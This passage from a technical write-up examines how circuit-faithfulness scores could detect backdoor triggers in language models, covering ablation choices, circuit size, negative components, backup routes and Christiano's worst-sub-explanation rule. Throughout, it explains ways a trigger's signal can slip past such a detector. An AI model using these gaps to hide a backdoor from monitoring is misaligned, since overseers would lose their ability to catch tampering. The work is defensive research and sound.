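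Even a well-chosen trusted input can't always be matched to $x$ word by word. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city" and "Paris is not a city". The extra word shifts every later word by one position, so resampling by position replaces the activation at "city" with the one at "a". They found that resampling did relatively little damage on the year task, where every prompt has the same structure, and much more on the name task, where the sentences vary.

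A nine-token trigger would therefore misalign an otherwise good patch input and could raise the score even if the backdoor did nothing. An experimenter can control for this by inserting a harmless phrase of the same length into clean prompts. Li and Janson's optimal constants for circuits avoid the problem because each component sends the same constant at every position after the first.

The trap can also affect the search for the circuit. If the search uses patch inputs that change only the names, the ablated edges still carry the sentence's grammar and subject, so the circuit doesn't need the parts that process them. Scoring that circuit with unrelated trusted inputs then removes that information, so ordinary prompts score high. A search with unrelated patch inputs has to keep those parts, which is harder. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that resampling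 from a model's whole training distribution was a much harder test to pass than mean ablation.

### Nodes, edges and token positions

Miller and colleagues recommend testing an edge circuit by ablating edges, since ablating only nodes leaves in connections that the search rejected. A detector should ablate edges too, because a trigger's signal could pass along the rejected connections. Ablating edges may also raise scores on clean inputs. In the name task, it pushed the circuit's logit gap past the model's, which a divergence score counts as a difference.

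Researchers sometimes specify the token positions at which each head belongs to a circuit. Miller and colleagues found that, on the name task, ablating at every position gave consistently lower faithfulness than ablating only at the specified ones. On the documentation task, taking the specified positions into account sharply reduced faithfulness, which suggests that the circuit's heads are also important at other positions.

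A detector that ablates only at chosen positions could leave a trigger elsewhere untouched. Keeping a head active only where clean inputs need it could help, because the head then couldn't read a trigger at another position. But this requires a rule for finding the corresponding positions in a new input, which is easy when every prompt has a repeated name in a known place and much harder for ordinary text.

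The fifth choice on Miller and colleagues' list, whether to ablate everything outside the circuit or restore the circuit itself, also affects detection. To restore the circuit, an experimenter runs the model on the patch input and replaces the circuit's activations with those from a full run on $x$. Those activations already contain whatever the circuit's heads received from the rest of the model. If a head outside the circuit detects the trigger and passes the signal to a head inside it, restoring the second head's activations also restores the signal. A detector should therefore run the circuit on $x$ and ablate the rest.

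### Variation between draws

A mean or optimal constant gives each input a single score, while resampling gives one for each patch input. If the scores of normal inputs vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{input}}$, and those from different patch inputs vary around each input's average by $\sigma_{\text{patch}}$, then averaging $k$ independent draws gives a total standard deviation of

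$$\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{input}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{patch}}^2/k}.$$

For example, with values of 0.3 and 2 nats, this is 2.02 for one draw, 0.50 for 25 and 0.36 for 100. It can't fall below 0.3, so more draws soon stop being worth the computation. Using the same patch inputs for every input also helps, because a patch input that raises all scores equally then leaves their order unchanged.

Mean ablation takes less compute than resampling, but it can give a considerably different result because the network isn't linear. It averages the activations and runs the network once, whereas resampling runs the network many times and averages the results.

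### What to report

Reproducing a result requires knowing more than which ablation was used. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran circuit discovery on the name task with thousands of combinations of published settings and turned each circuit into a short standard description of its size and main layers. Two combinations gave different descriptions 73% of the time. Fixing the ablation method reduced this only to 70%, while fixing the metric reduced it to 59%. The interaction between the ablation method and the source of patch inputs accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale).

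An experimenter testing the detector should report at least these settings:

- The replacement value, and whether the search and the scoring used the same one. For averages and optimal constants, this includes which inputs produced them and how many there were. The threshold should come from inputs that played no part in choosing these values.
- Where the patch inputs came from, how the experimenter matched them to each input, and whether any contained the trigger. Clean and triggered inputs need the same procedure.
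- The number of patch inputs per score, how the scores were combined, and how much they varied between draws.
- Whether the ablation applied to nodes or edges, at which token positions, and how it handled inputs of different lengths.
- The divergence measure, and the position in the text where the experimenter computed it.
- The full distributions of clean and triggered scores, along with scores for clean inputs containing a harmless phrase as long as the trigger.

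## How do circuit size and the choice among equally good circuits change the score?

The score also depends on how much of the model the experimenter ablates, whatever value replaces the ablated activations. A circuit that keeps every edge is the full model, so every input scores zero. If the circuit keeps no edges, its output doesn't depend on the input, so almost every input gets a high score. A useful detector therefore needs a circuit that keeps some of the edges but not all of them.

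### From the empty circuit to the full model

Adding edges that ordinary inputs need lowers clean scores. It can also raise triggered scores, because the circuit then gives the normal answer more firmly while the model gives the attacker's. Triggered scores fall once the circuit includes edges that carry the trigger's signal. A search on clean inputs starts with the edges that ordinary inputs need, because they reduce the divergence most, and should add edges that only the backdoor uses much later. The separation should therefore be best at an intermediate size, when the circuit has most of the ordinary mechanism and little of the backdoor.

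In the two-answer model from earlier, the attacker's answer is 4 logits below the normal one on clean inputs and 4 logits above it on triggered ones. The empty circuit gives each answer a probability of 50%. The shares in this table are invented.

| Circuit | Ordinary preference kept | Trigger's effect kept | Clean score (nats) | Triggered score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
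| Small | 50% | 0% | 0.07 | 2.00 |
| Medium | 90% | 10% | 0.002 | 2.72 |
| Large | 100% | 75% | 0 | 0.07 |
| Full model | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

If the trigger used the same edges as ordinary inputs, the two shares would rise together and there might be no useful peak.

Even an empty circuit can sometimes score well. If nearly all clean inputs have the same answer, an empty circuit under mean ablation may give that answer every time. Its AUROC could then be close to 1, even though it only flags inputs with rare answers. An experimenter should therefore include the empty circuit in any comparison, and credit a nonempty circuit only with its improvement over the empty circuit's score.

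A sweep over sizes would locate the peak:

1. Take a backdoored model and split the clean inputs into one set for the search, one for the threshold and one for testing.
2. Find circuits at a range of sizes, from a tenth of a percent of the edges up to all of them, and add the empty circuit.
3. Score the clean test inputs and the triggered inputs at every size, with patch inputs from the trusted set.
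4. Plot the AUROC against size, along with the share of triggered inputs caught at a fixed false positive rate.
5. Repeat with other random seeds and other backdoors.

A defender has no triggered inputs, so they can't measure where the peak is. They would need a rule that uses only clean inputs, such as choosing the size at which the 99th percentile of clean scores stops falling much. The sweep would show how far the size chosen by such a rule is from the peak.

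### Faithfulness against size

Researchers have measured something like the clean half of this sweep. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, faithfulness $f$ is 0 for the empty circuit and 1 for a circuit whose average logit gap equals the model's. They measure it at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges, and summarise the curve by its distance from 1:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk,$$

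where $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges.

For the name task in GPT-2 small, circuits made of random edges had a distance of 0.75. The formula gives this value if faithfulness stays at 0 until the circuit has half the edges, then rises linearly to 1, so a random half of the edges apparently does no better than none. The attribution-patching circuits found with matched patch inputs had a distance of only 0.03. On a set of hard school science questions, no method got below 0.18 with Llama 3.1 8B.

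These figures barely reflect how faithful small circuits are. Together, the circuits with fewer than 1% of the edges add at most about 0.01 to the distance if their faithfulness is between 0 and 1, so a method can have a distance of 0.03 even if its smallest circuits fail completely. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* used its own variants of the name task and kept 5% of GPT-2's edges. When plain attribution patching chose the edges, faithfulness ranged from −0.85 to 0.40 on the same variants used in the search.

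Bhaskar and colleagues measured KL divergence, which is closer to what a detector uses. On a version of the name task with 30 sentence templates, they compared circuits with about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges, or roughly 1,100. The average divergence was 0.25 nats for edge pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for attribution patching. A circuit that split its probability evenly between the two names would score about 0.69. Edge pruning also needed about 390 edges to match the model as well as ACDC did with about 1,040. The best circuit size for a detector will therefore depend on the algorithm used to find the circuit.

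The same researchers found very small circuits in CodeLlama-13B that evaluate Boolean expressions like "(not False) and True". The full model has 3.9 million edges, while one circuit, found using prompts with instructions, had 1,041. Its accuracy was 79%, close to the model's 82%, but it gave the same answer as the model on only 90% of those prompts. A detector that flagged every disagreement would therefore have flagged 10% of these ordinary inputs. On prompts with worked examples instead of instructions, it would have flagged 21%.

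A closer match between the circuit and the model can require many more edges. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that a standard model needed 4,000 edges to reach 90% faithfulness on the name task and 16,000 to reach 95%. An adversarially trained version needed only 1,000 and 2,000. Any of the 12,000 edges the standard model needed to go from 90% to 95% could also carry a trigger's signal. Adversarial training might therefore make this kind of detector easier to build, though the comparison involved no backdoors.

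Researchers looking for explanations often stop before this point. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, selects the smallest circuit whose average faithfulness reaches 85%. This is sensible for someone who wants to read the circuit, but the average doesn't show how poorly the circuit matches the model on its worst inputs.

All these curves are averages over clean inputs, and averages can hide errors that matter to a detector. Suppose the model's logit gap is 2 on each of two inputs, and the circuit's is 1 on the first and 3 on the second. Wu and colleagues describe two ways to summarise how well the circuit matches the model. Dividing the circuit's total gap by the model's gives a perfect 1, while averaging the errors on each input gives 50%. They consider the first better for judging circuit discovery, but a detector scores each input separately, so the errors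 don't cancel.

Average faithfulness doesn't reliably rank circuits of equal size either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found that it misranked 13% to 24% of pairs under ordinary resampling, depending on the algorithm.

### When the smallest faithful circuit is the wrong one

One reason to choose the smallest of several circuits that are about equally faithful is that it leaves the least room for a backdoor. However, Oliver Daniels cautioned that a small circuit can match the model by leaving out both a negative component and the positive component that offsets it.

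Suppose that components' contributions to the output simply add up, and that an ablated component contributes nothing. On trusted inputs, two positive components contribute $p_1 = +2$ and $p_2 = +2$, and a negative component contributes $n = -2$. The full output is

$$2 - 2 + 2 = 2.$$

The circuit $\{p_1\}$ also gives 2, so it matches perfectly with one component.

Now take an anomalous input on which $p_2$ contributes nothing and a new component contributes $p_3 = +2$. The full output is still 2.

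| Circuit | Output on trusted inputs | Output on the anomalous input | Gap from the model on the anomalous input |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{p_1\}$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $\{p_2\}$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $\{p_1, n, p_2\}$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With the circuit $\{p_1\}$, the detector misses the anomaly. With the larger circuit, it catches the anomaly because that circuit includes the negative component, which something has to compensate for. If the output is the logit gap between two answers, the larger circuit's score is 0.33 nats.

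The smallest circuit isn't unique here. $\{p_2\}$ is as small and as faithful as $\{p_1\}$, and it catches the anomaly. The trusted data gives no reason to choose one over the other.

The search method affects which circuit is found. An algorithm like ACDC, which tests removals one at a time, would keep all three components if it started with them, because removing any one changes the output by 2. A method that optimises all the components together can find the smaller circuit, because removing $n$ and $p_2$ at once changes nothing. Better optimisation may therefore produce a worse detector. Daniels also warned that searching for the circuit that performs best, instead of the one that matches the model most closely, discourages negative components.

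The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues illustrates how much this choice can matter. They built one set of circuits from the edges with the largest effects in either direction, and another from the edges that help the task most. When they measured each edge's effect exactly for the name task in GPT-2 small, the first set had a distance from the model of only 0.02. The second had an average faithfulness of 2.30 across sizes, so on average these circuits favored the right name more than twice as strongly as the model did.

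A test for missing components wouldn't necessarily help. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if removing the same components from the circuit and the model leaves the two outputs equal. In the example, after $p_1$ is removed, the circuit outputs 0 and the model outputs $-2 + 2 = 0$, so $\{p_1\}$ passes the test.

Daniels discussed two remedies. The first uses the adversary that Redwood Research proposed for causal scrubbing. Starting from $\{p_1\}$, the adversary adds $n$, which lowers the output to 0. The other side then has to add $p_2$ to restore the output, which gives the larger circuit. ARC had found that such a debate doesn't converge in general, but Daniels thought it might still find most of the important components in practice.

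The second remedy is to leave out negative components and explain what remains. The experimenter first searches for the best-performing version of the model, with no penalty on size. In the example, this version drops $n$ and gives 4. The experimenter then looks for the smallest circuit that recovers a share $1-\tau$ of that performance, for a small tolerance $\tau$. Since $p_1$ alone now recovers only half, the circuit must also keep $p_2$.

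The detector must then compare the circuit with the version of the model that has no negative components. On the anomalous input, that version gives $p_1 + p_3 = 4$ and the circuit $\{p_1, p_2\}$ gives 2, so the gap is 2. Compared with the full model, the same circuit would have a gap of 0 on the anomalous input and 2 on every trusted one, so the trusted inputs would look more anomalous. The reference version also has to keep $p_3$, which does nothing on trusted inputs, so it should be built by removing the components that hurt from the full model rather than by collecting the components that help.

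Daniels preferred this remedy because it is simple, but acknowledged that it assumes the components' contributions add up, which isn't true in general. A component's contribution may be negative on one input and positive on another.

Using a bigger circuit doesn't solve the problem, because once the circuit includes $p_3$, it outputs 2 on the anomalous input and the gap disappears again.

### Backup routes

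The opposite mistake, flagging a harmless input, can happen when the model has two routes to the same answer. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues analyse this by treating parts of a circuit as logic gates. Each gate describes how a receiver's effect depends on the components that send it signals.

| Gate | When the receiver has its effect | What the smallest faithful circuit keeps |
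|---|---|---|
| AND | only when every sender is active | every edge |
| OR | when at least one sender is active | any one edge |
| ADDER | more strongly with each active sender | every edge |

In GPT-2 small, removing one edge of an OR gate barely changed the KL divergence on the name task, so a search for a small circuit will drop the spare edges. Chen and colleagues found that OR gates almost always receive edges from components with the same function, so these edges do look like backups. The inputs to an AND gate usually come from components with different functions.

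Suppose routes A and B can each give the normal answer a lead of 4 logits, and the lead is still 4 when both are active. Both are active on the trusted inputs, and the circuit keeps only A. If A is inactive on a new input, the model still reaches a lead of 4 through B, but the circuit's lead is 0, so the score is 0.60 nats. A trigger with half its effect outside the circuit got the same score in the earlier example.

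Chen and colleagues explain why ordinary searches miss backup routes. These searches start from the normal run and ablate edges. Ablating one edge of an OR gate has no visible effect, because the other edge still activates the gate. The reverse procedure starts from a run on the patch input and restores edges from the normal run. Restoring one edge switches on an OR gate, so its edges are easy to find. But this procedure can miss the edges of AND gates, because restoring only one of them does nothing.

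Their solution is to search in both directions at once. In the notation used earlier, where $C(x,x')$ is the circuit run on $x$ with ablated edges taking their values from $x'$, the search minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,C(x,x')\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x')\,\|\,C(x',x)\big).$$

The second term penalises a circuit that leaves out a backup route, because the ablated route would then carry the signal from $x$ into a run meant to reproduce the answer to $x'$. At the same number of edges, the resulting circuits matched GPT-2 small about as well as ordinary ones on the name task. Removing them from the model did more damage than removing ordinary ones, which suggests they contained more of the routes the model can use. The method misses some cases, such as gates that respond only when exactly one sender is active.

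Including every backup would prevent some false alarms, but it would also let through a trigger that acts through a backup. Daniels suggested that a circuit for anomaly detection may not need to be complete, and that it could be reasonable to flag an input that only the backup explains. It seems sensible to use the trusted set to decide whether to include a backup. If some trusted inputs rely on B alone, the circuit needs B. If none do, relying on B alone is the kind of anomaly the detector is meant to catch, although it may be harmless.

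### Many circuits with the same faithfulness

Backup routes are one reason a search can return different circuits for the same behaviour. Chen and colleagues ran each algorithm with 30 random seeds and counted the edges that appeared in one circuit of a pair but not the other. For 1,000-edge circuits on the name task, ordinary edge pruning produced about 90 more such edges per pair than the two-way search did. The excess was about 22 for ACDC and 5 for attribution patching, which finds no OR edges and so involves fewer arbitrary choices.

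*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a model's circuits for a task as non-unique if two different circuits both preserve the model's performance to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The non-uniqueness is strong if the two circuits also have little overlap, measured as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one.

In a very small network, one can check every circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every circuit that could be made by removing neurons and connections, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly.

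They then trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and extracted its last few layers. Those layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that could each perform the layers' task. They argue that choosing the sparsest circuit wouldn't settle which explanation is right, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which do many tasks with the same weights, but nobody can exhaustively count the circuits in one.

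Ties like these matter only if the tied circuits disagree on new inputs. A 2026 replication on a similar scale tested this by enumerating the circuits of tiny XOR networks, then adding noise to the inputs or making them much larger than in training. For a network trained on noisy inputs, the two best circuits matched the full model fairly well and could not be distinguished by the tests. For one trained on almost exact zeros and ones, the best circuits behaved very differently away from the four standard inputs. One stayed closer to the model under noise, while another did better on large inputs.

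Trusted inputs can't show which of the equally good circuits to use, because all the circuits match the model on them. The circuits differ on unfamiliar inputs, where the score is supposed to be informative, so whether the detector flags an input could depend on the random seed of the circuit search.

### Scoring by the worst sub-explanation

In Paul Christiano's proposal for ARC, the detector considers every explanation that accounts for nearly all of the trusted behaviour and uses whichever accounts for the new input least. This avoids having to choose the one right explanation.

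1. Find an explanation $\pi$ of the behaviour on the trusted set. It may combine many mechanisms, including some bad ones.
2. Choose a small constant $\varepsilon$, larger than the share of trusted cases that could have a bad cause.
3. Call a part of the explanation, $\pi' \subseteq \pi$, "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the trusted behaviour.
4. For a new input, compute how much of the behaviour each plausibly good part accounts for, and take the minimum.
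5. Flag the input if the minimum is low.

An advantage of this rule is that the trusted set needn't be perfectly clean. If tampering causes one trusted case in a thousand and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, some plausibly good part leaves out the tampering and so fails to explain a new case of it.

In the simplest version, each case has exactly one of $N$ causes, with shares $q_1, \dots, q_N$ that add up to 1. Suppose there are four causes, with shares of 70%, 25%, 4.5% and 0.5%. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, a plausibly good part can leave out only the fourth cause. A new input with that cause gets a minimum of 0, so the detector flags it, while inputs with the other causes pass. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, a part can also leave out the third cause, so the detector flags inputs with either the third or the fourth cause.

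In this version, the rule flags every cause whose share is at most $\varepsilon$. If all the causes are harmless, the false positive rate is

$$\sum_{k:\,q_k \le \varepsilon} q_k.$$

The false alarm rate can be far higher than $\varepsilon$. If there are 100 equally common causes and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, a circuit can leave out any one of them, so the detector flags every input. With $\varepsilon = 0.9\%$ it flags none. Christiano gives an example with a billion equally important factors and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a billion. He thought such false alarms could be managed by making $\varepsilon$ smaller or by having the AI choose plans that succeed for the usual mix of reasons. But $\varepsilon$ can't go below the share of bad cases in the trusted set, and if a model relies on many rare mechanisms, that minimum may be close to the value at which false alarms start.

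For circuits, the rule scores an input by the largest gap among all sub-circuits that are faithful enough on the trusted set. In the example with the negative component, $\{p_1\}$, $\{p_2\}$ and $\{p_1, n, p_2\}$ all qualify. Their gaps on the anomalous input are 0, 2 and 2, so the score is 2 and the detector flags the input. Using only $\{p_1\}$, which a search might have returned, would have given a score of 0 and missed the anomaly.

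Christiano's rule depends on which parts count as candidates. He wanted choosing a part to be like picking terms from a sum. If a candidate could instead treat individual cases as good or bad arbitrarily, it could leave out any chosen input while losing almost no coverage, and the minimum would be meaningless. Sub-circuits meet this requirement reasonably well because each one keeps or drops a component for all inputs, but the search has much more freedom when circuits are made of single neurons. Ordinary examples of a task also share few of their important neurons, so many harmless inputs could depend on something that a plausible sub-circuit leaves out.

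Checking all the sub-circuits is rarely possible. The 68-edge circuit that ACDC found for continuing a date range has $2^{68}$ of them, or about $3 \times 10^{20}$. A defender could instead run the search with many seeds, keep every circuit that is faithful enough, and use the highest score. This would miss some sub-circuits, but the result would depend less on one arbitrary choice of circuit.

Christiano also sketched a way to avoid flagging a good but unfamiliar plan. In his vault example, suppose a camera and a pressure plate both indicate that the diamond is safe. From the parts of the explanation that account for both sensors' readings on the new input, the detector picks the one that accounts least for why the readings *agree*. If a new defence protects the diamond, both readings depend on the diamond, so any part that accounts for both also accounts for their agreement. If a thief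 fakes both readings, a part can include the effect on each sensor and still leave out the link between the two fakes. Christiano had set this idea aside until the details of explanations were clearer. It couldn't be applied directly to an ordinary circuit, because keeping the edges that affect both readings also keeps their agreement.

Christiano's rule uses the worst circuit, whereas the approach for trusted sets with several mechanisms flags an input only if *no* circuit matches the model. In the negative-component example, the second approach would miss the anomaly because $\{p_1\}$ matches. In the example with backup routes A and B, it would correctly pass a harmless input that uses only B, which Christiano's rule would flag because the circuit with only A fails. A defender could combine the two by grouping trusted inputs by mechanism, applying Christiano's rule within each group, and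 flagging any input that fails in every group.

The threshold also has to change when several circuits contribute to one score. If 30 circuits each have a threshold that flags 1% of normal inputs, flagging every input that at least one circuit flags gives a false positive rate between 1% and 30%, or 26% if the circuits' errors are independent. A single threshold on the highest of the 30 scores can be set to flag only 1% of normal inputs, but it will usually be higher than the threshold for one circuit, so weak triggers are more likely to be missed.
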